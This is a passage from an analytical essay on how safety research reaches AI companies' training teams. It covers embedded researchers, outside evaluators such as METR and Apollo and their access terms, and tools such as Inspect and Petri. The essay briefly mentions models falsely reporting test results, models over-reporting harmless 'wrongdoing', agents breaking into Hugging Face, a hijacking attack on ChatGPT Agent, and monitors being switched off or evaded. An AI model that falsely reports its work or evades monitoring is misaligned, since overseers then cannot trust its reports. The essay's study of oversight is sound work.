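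It falls to about 45 per cent after a year. After 17 months it drops below 40 per cent, and she would turn down a dataset with a 40 per cent risk, even though she would have argued for using it when she arrived. She would probably call this experience, and she might be right. If she has met customers who lost work because of a small drop in coding quality, she has good reason to take such drops more seriously. But the company has lost the opinion it placed her there to provide if she has only grown tired of objecting.

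Regular contact with her old team would slow the change. If the safety team also pulls her limit 5 per cent of the way back to 67 per cent each month, the limit settles at 43.5 per cent and she keeps supporting the dataset. Real opinions don't move this smoothly, but the example shows why it matters whom an embedded researcher still talks to.

A safety researcher inside a training team may also keep her opinion but stop voicing it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote that the company's communications about their case had discouraged open disagreement, according to ABC News. OpenAI's research leaders answered that safety debates happen there daily and are "often spirited and highly critical", in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Both descriptions could be accurate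 if staff argue freely about methods but hesitate to oppose a launch. A researcher whose manager is responsible for that launch has more reason to hesitate than one in a separate team.

### Ways to keep an independent view

One remedy is to give the embedded researcher two managers. The head of post-training could set her daily tasks, while a safety manager could judge the technical quality of her work and have an equal say in her pay. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen studied this kind of arrangement in 86 project teams at nine organisations (*Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, 1985). Teams tended to perform better when project managers and the heads of specialist departments had balanced influence over pay and promotion. Performance was highest when the project manager had more influence within the organisation and the department head had more influence over technical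 details.

At the invented company, this would mean that the head of post-training sets the launch schedule and the safety manager decides whether a test for false reports is good enough. Katz and Allen found only a correlation, though. They also measured how well projects performed rather than how independent specialists were, and a project can perform well by its managers' standards even if a specialist's warning is ignored.

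Having two managers also helps less if both report to the same person. Shah's manager at Google DeepMind also co-leads post-training, so she has to weigh his advice about a launch against her own responsibility for the model. An embedded researcher therefore needs a way to raise objections without going through the people in charge of the launch. OpenAI has several bodies that could serve this purpose. After their dismissal, the three researchers addressed a letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. A company could let any embedded researcher write to such a committee before a launch and require the committee to answer in writing. The committee would need the power to delay the launch if the objection was sound.

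A fixed return date is a simpler safeguard. In *The Effects of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Performance* (1982), Katz studied 50 research and development groups and found that those with stable membership grew more isolated from outside sources of information. Groups together for about five years or more tended to perform worse. A researcher can lose touch with her own field well before then, but she needs several months to learn how the training system works. A stay of six months to a year seems reasonable, although no study of AI companies supports a particular length.

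The company could also have different people help the training team and judge the resulting model. If the embedded researcher built the dataset, someone else should decide whether the model's false reports have become rare enough for release. In the earlier table, an embedded researcher deals with 24 per cent of problems and a separate team with 18 per cent. Together they would deal with about 38 per cent if their successes were independent. The real gain would be smaller because some problems are hard for everyone to see, and managers who ignore one warning may ignore the other.

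### Evaluators who work inside but belong elsewhere

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began embedding evaluators employed by other organisations. These evaluators mainly check the company's claims and don't usually try to land changes, so they address lost independence more than heterophily. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk directly to employees. This would give them the early knowledge that Chen wants safety staff to have, without making their careers depend on the launch.

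The terms of a placement determine how much of that benefit they get. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six keep their work separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The table compares the two arrangements, and its information on Apollo's terms comes from Mowshowitz and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

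| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information, apart from a few categories | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can remove details in categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
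| If they disagree | METR can say publicly that Anthropic removed too much | Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions |
| What staff say in conversation | Covered by the general publication terms | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof to publish it |

The restrictions on Apollo's conversations could keep it from hearing about some problems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal chat. An engineer may mention a problem over lunch that he would never put in a document, but he is less likely to mention it if the company has to know about the conversation first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't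 on the list. It also said that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since a remark in conversation can be wrong. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate, embarrassing remark out of a report if Apollo can't prove it another way. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

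Some embedded outsiders work more like colleagues than inspectors. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. Goodfire's staff may therefore get more changes adopted than Apollo's, but they will also have more to lose if the relationship with OpenAI deteriorates.

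Having a different employer doesn't fully protect an evaluator's judgement. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and he found that its staff had deferred too much to them. Those supervisors had a public employer and legal powers, while METR and Apollo work inside AI companies by invitation.

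Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company. Such rules deal with money and future jobs, but they don't stop an evaluator from coming to like the people she sits with, so an assessor might also rotate its staff. A company could do the same with its own embedded researchers.

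For a single dataset or test, a secondment with a return date seems the best of these options, because the researcher needs to learn how the training system works but has little reason to stay once an engineer can maintain the change. A launch decision needs someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. A company could use both arrangements, and neither requires it to merge all its reporting lines.

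### Measuring whether embedding works

No company discussed here has published a measure of how much safety work its production teams adopted before and after its reorganisation. Both the stated reasons for the reorganisations and the critics' objections are therefore predictions.

Even a company with good records could misread them. Suppose a separate safety team makes 40 proposals in a year and gets 10 accepted, or 25 per cent. After merging with the training team, it makes 15 and gets 9 accepted, or 60 per cent. The acceptance rate has more than doubled, although fewer changes have reached the model. The researchers may have stopped proposing weak ideas, or anything their new manager would dislike. To find out which, the company would need a record of ideas that people considered but never proposed, perhaps from a confidential survey.

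Other events can also distort the comparison. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face. If its engineers accepted more safety work that autumn, the break-in would be at least as likely a cause as the reorganisation.

A company could learn more by choosing at random which projects get embedded researchers, though small numbers would still be a problem. If production teams adopted 16 of 40 proposals from embedded researchers and 10 of 40 from other researchers, the gap of 15 percentage points would be about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 160 proposals in each group and the same rates, the gap would be about three times its standard error. Few companies have that many proposals in a year, so they might have to run the trial over several models or pool their results.

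The count should record whether each change is still in the next model and how early someone first raised each serious problem. The company should also ask embedded researchers, before and after their stay, how much risk to the coding scores they would accept for a given safety benefit. If their answers move towards the engineers' without new evidence to explain the shift, embedding has changed their priorities.

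## How can researchers outside a company reach its engineers?

A university researcher can't move her desk next to a company's post-training team. She may not know who is on it, and company rules may stop its engineers from telling her how they train models. Suppose the researcher with the 1,000 coding tasks for catching false test reports works at a university and wants AI companies to run them on every new model. The engineers she needs to reach have never heard of her and don't have to answer her emails.

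Companies that sell software to programmers at other companies have a similar problem, and many deal with it by employing developer relations staff, who help outside engineers use a tool or practice.

### What developer relations involves

The table shows the main parts of the job, what each would mean for the researcher's test, and which difference between her and an engineer it would reduce.

| Part of the job | What she would do | Difference it reduces |
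|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Write a page that defines "false report" and gives the test's running time and cost | Vocabulary: he doesn't have to work out her terms from a paper |
| Working example | Supply a script that tests a public model in ten minutes and shows the expected result | Skills: he can start without knowing how to build an evaluation |
| Integration help | Adapt the test to the software he already uses, and answer him when it fails | Working conditions: the test fits his tools and schedule |
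| Carrying complaints back | Record what annoys users and change the test | Knowledge of production: she learns what his work demands |

When a researcher takes engineers' complaints back to her laboratory, the main benefit is what she learns. For example, an engineer might complain that the researcher's test marks honest replies as false whenever a log runs past 10,000 lines, because the test program reads only the beginning. The researcher can fix the fault in an hour. She also learns that production logs are much longer than the ones in her laboratory, which she might never have found out from published papers.

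According to Rogers, people adopt an innovation faster when it is better than what they use now, fits their existing methods, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and produces results that others can see. Developer relations can help with all of these except the first. Good documentation can't improve a researcher's test that finds nothing the company's own tests miss, though it will help engineers discover this sooner.

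Rogers also found that people adopt an innovation faster, and keep it longer, when they can modify it. An engineer who replaces some of the 1,000 tasks with his own team's may be more likely to keep running the test, but his scores would no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

For *What Makes APIs Hard to Learn?* (2009), Martin Robillard asked developers at Microsoft what had made APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another, hard to learn. The most common obstacle was poor documentation and other learning material. The finding is a good reason to write better instructions, but it doesn't show how many more developers would use a tool that had them.

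Supporting a tool's users also takes time, and universities seldom give credit for it. If 20 teams each send the researcher two questions a month and each takes an hour to answer, she spends one working week a month on support. A laboratory that wants companies to use its tools may need to hire someone to do it.

### Two open-source safety tools

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations. Anyone can read, use and change its code. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset of tasks, a solver that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the results. For the researcher's test, the solver would let the model write and run code in an isolated environment, and the scorer would compare the model's final reply with the log. An engineer could run the same test on another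 company's model by changing a setting.

The institute provides documentation, worked examples, an extension for a widely used code editor, and a viewer that shows what the model did on each task. An engineer who doubts a score can open the transcript and check it, much as the assemblers in Bechky's study could examine the disputed part. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 100 ready-made tests, many from outside contributors.

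Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is for researchers who have a concern about a model but no test for it yet. The researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a model finding evidence of fraud at the firm where it works. An "auditor" model then writes the staff's messages and makes up the tool outputs, and the model being tested responds over many turns. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 of these descriptions.

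Some of those models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as a company that put sugar in its candy. A score for reporting wrongdoing would not show this, so an engineer still has to read some transcripts. Petri runs on Inspect, so a team already using Inspect can try it with little extra work.

Several organisations have used these tools. METR announced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had switched from its own software to Inspect for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete. Google DeepMind has published some of its tests for dangerous capabilities in Inspect's format. The UK institute used an early version of Petri to prepare tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

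This is good evidence that the tools spread between organisations. But the known users are mostly safety researchers, who already share the makers' vocabulary and aims. When a safety researcher at Google DeepMind writes a test in Inspect, the tool is being used at another organisation, but not by a production team. No public record appears to show production engineers routinely running either tool on each new version of a model.

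Download counts are poor evidence of how many engineers use a safety testing tool. A team's automated system may install the package again every time someone changes the code. At 40 changes a day, it would download the package 840 times in a month of 21 working days, even if nobody looked at the scores. Another company may download the package once, keep its own copy, and let a thousand engineers use it. Better evidence would be a safety report that gives a score from the tool, or a bug report from an engineer who ran it on a model before release.

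### Visits to busy doctors

The closest tested comparison to integration help comes from medicine. Drug companies have long sent sales representatives, or "detailers", to doctors' offices to promote their products. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai tried using the same approach to bring doctors unbiased evidence, a method now known as academic detailing, and reported the results in *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach* (1983).

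Avorn and Soumerai's trial covered 435 doctors in four states who prescribed drugs the two researchers considered overused, including the painkiller propoxyphene. They randomly assigned the doctors to receive printed material by post, the same kind of material plus an offer of visits from a clinical pharmacist, or neither. Doctors offered visits reduced their prescribing of these drugs by 14 per cent compared with those who received nothing. Printed material alone had no such effect. The reduction lasted for at least nine months, and the doctors did not significantly increase their use of expensive substitutes.

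Printed material resembles documentation, so the result suggests that publishing instructions and waiting for engineers to use them may not be enough. The comparison is imperfect because the leaflets were meant to persuade doctors to give up something they had chosen to do, whereas an engineer who opens a tool's documentation usually already has some interest in it.

Later trials also found that visits help. *Educational outreach visits*, a Cochrane review by O'Brien and colleagues (2007), covered 69 studies with more than 15,000 health professionals. The median gain in compliance with the recommended practice was 5.6 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3 and 9 points. Avorn and Soumerai's 14 per cent is a relative reduction, so it can't be compared directly with these figures. If a doctor prescribed the wrong drug in 40 of 100 cases, a 14 per cent reduction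 would also be 5.6 points.

Soumerai and Avorn's *Principles of Educational Outreach* (1990) explains how to conduct these visits. The visitor should begin by finding out why doctors prescribe as they do. She should present both sides of a controversy, keep the material short, repeat the main points, and return later to encourage doctors who have changed. The advice to begin with the doctor's reasons resembles Shah's advice to ask a company before starting a project. A researcher who followed it would ask an engineer how his team currently checks for false reports before showing him her test.

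These trials probably overstate what a visitor could achieve at an AI company. The doctors could usually act on their own authority, as in the opinion-leader trials, and the pharmacists needed only an appointment. A visitor to an AI company may have to sign a confidentiality agreement before anyone will discuss how the company tests its models.

### How security tools reach developers

Many developers hear about a tool without a visit from its maker. For *Social Influences on Secure Development Tool Adoption* (2014), Shundan Xiao, Jim Witschey and Emerson Murphy-Hill drew on diffusion research and interviewed 42 professional developers about tools that find or fix security flaws in code. They found that adoption depended on developers' social surroundings at work and on how they heard about the tools. Some participants trusted developers with strong online reputations as much as they trusted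 their own colleagues.

This finding suggests that an outside researcher can earn an engineer's trust without meeting him. She might earn it by answering questions in public for several years and admitting when her test is wrong. But people can't always say accurately what persuaded them, and 42 interviews can't show how common this kind of trust is.

In *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (2015), Witschey and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey of developers from 14 companies and five mailing lists. They identified 39 predictors of whether a developer used security tools. The strongest was being able to see peers use them, which was a better predictor than believing that security was important. Company rules may explain part of this, since a developer whose employer requires a tool will both use it and see colleagues using it. Still, the result suggests that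 the university researcher would benefit from asking the first engineers who use her test to describe it publicly, with their employer's approval.

The point in their work at which engineers see a tool's findings can greatly affect whether they act on them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, a program that finds bugs by analysing code. The Infer team first ran it overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the bugs it found to developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each code change while colleagues were reviewing it. Developers fixed more than 70 per cent of the bugs it reported this way, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

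This was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial. The later warnings also concerned code that the developer had just written and still remembered, which is much of the reason for showing them then. A safety test might benefit similarly from having its results appear next to the coding scores when engineers compare two versions of a model. The university researcher can write the software to do this, but only the company can install it. The Infer team had the advantage of working at Facebook.

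### What access can add

Outside testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, got OpenAI to change a product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. This helped the testers understand how the system worked before they tried to break the released version.

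Outside testers found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They got past those protections by combining the flaws with a trick that takes control of the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and it could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI, which is reporting its own success, describes the result as a real improvement in security. Both sides already wanted to remove such flaws, so a researcher who wants a company to accept slower replies for the sake of honesty would have a harder task.

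Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need to see more than a finished product, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures and norms around a model. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has given outsiders earlier versions of its models since GPT-4. This lets outsiders test sooner but reveals little about procedures. An outsider would probably have to talk to engineers or read their messages to learn, for example, that they routinely switch off a slow monitor.

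### Whom can OpenAI's assessors talk to?

OpenAI announced embedded assessors in November 2026. The rules for their work show how much an outsider can learn about production, even when working inside the company, though the assessors aren't trying to get changes adopted.

The access that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised outside evaluators in September. OpenAI chooses the employees on Apollo's approved list, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo can examine relevant code, datasets and records of reinforcement learning, and query intermediate versions of a model. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it can't withhold information merely because it might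 look bad.

Even a list that OpenAI draws up in good faith could leave out the people who know about a problem. Suppose that 5 of 200 employees know that a monitor misses certain kinds of internal work. A random list of 20 names would have about a 59 per cent chance of including none of the five, and a random list of 60 would have about a 16 per cent chance. A real list would probably favour people who work on the topic, which should improve the odds. Apollo can also ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, but it has to know whom to ask for.

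Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

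Researchers could help other outsiders by publishing which of their requests a company refused. If Transluce reported that OpenAI had refused to let it see a certain kind of training record, a university researcher could design a test that doesn't need one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential.

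The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal chat, where an engineer might complain that a safety test takes six hours and that everyone ignores it before a launch. An assessor might not think to ask about that in an interview. For a researcher who wants to know why engineers don't use safety tools, the complaint could be more useful than the source code.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than being hired for one specific job. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating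 for small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

Mowshowitz, who quotes Balesni's post, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

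Mother Jones also reports that the three outside researchers in the earlier investigation of the attack on Hugging Face spent only six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Apollo's four months should allow its team to read more of the material itself.

OpenAI pointed to the lack of common standards and also defended the depth of the access. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said assessors would talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

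The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's point about standards is also fair, since Anthropic had said in September that none existed. But METR published a proposal in October, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was less extensive than that proposal. METR's first assessment will cover only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Once the assessors publish their reports, it will be clearer whether the narrower access is enough to answer their specific questions.

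### Anthropic's tiers of access

At Anthropic, METR's team can talk to staff much more freely. Its access excludes customer data, legally privileged information, and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that these terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic may give it more access after the review, so an outsider may be able to earn trust with a small piece of work.

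The terms are also negotiable. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff. Engineers might say more in private than in front of their managers, though they would still have to trust METR to protect their identities.

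Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as the company does. That would close much of the knowledge gap between them, but very few researchers can work this way. Six people from METR may come to understand Anthropic's engineers well, but they can't pass on everything they learn to a university researcher with a new test.

### What an outsider can do without permission

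The university researcher can reduce differences in vocabulary on her own. She can also make her test quick to set up, measure its running time, and answer complaints promptly. If she wants to propose a training method, she can try it on a large open-weight model, which anyone can download. This makes her circumstances more like the engineer's, though she still lacks his mix of training data and her grant may not cover renting enough chips.

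An outside researcher needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, to have her test run on every new version, or to hear engineers' candid reasons for refusing it. Not knowing their reasons may hold her back most. If nobody answers her email, she can't tell whether the engineers found the test too slow, disagreed with its purpose or never opened the message. A company could help many outsiders with little effort by naming someone to answer such proposals in a sentence or two.

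Even good developer relations and full access would not make a company care about the result. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A test that engineers can run easily may also achieve little if it has no effect on a launch.

If the company is interested but doesn't want an outsider working in its office, the researcher can ask it to run her test and send her only the scores. This reveals much less to her than working there would, but she can't investigate a surprising result. If the rate of false reports rises from 3 per cent in one version to 12 per cent in the next, the model may have become less honest, or the company may have changed the format of its logs. An engineer could read ten of the transcripts and tell her which explanation fits, without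 sending her any confidential text.
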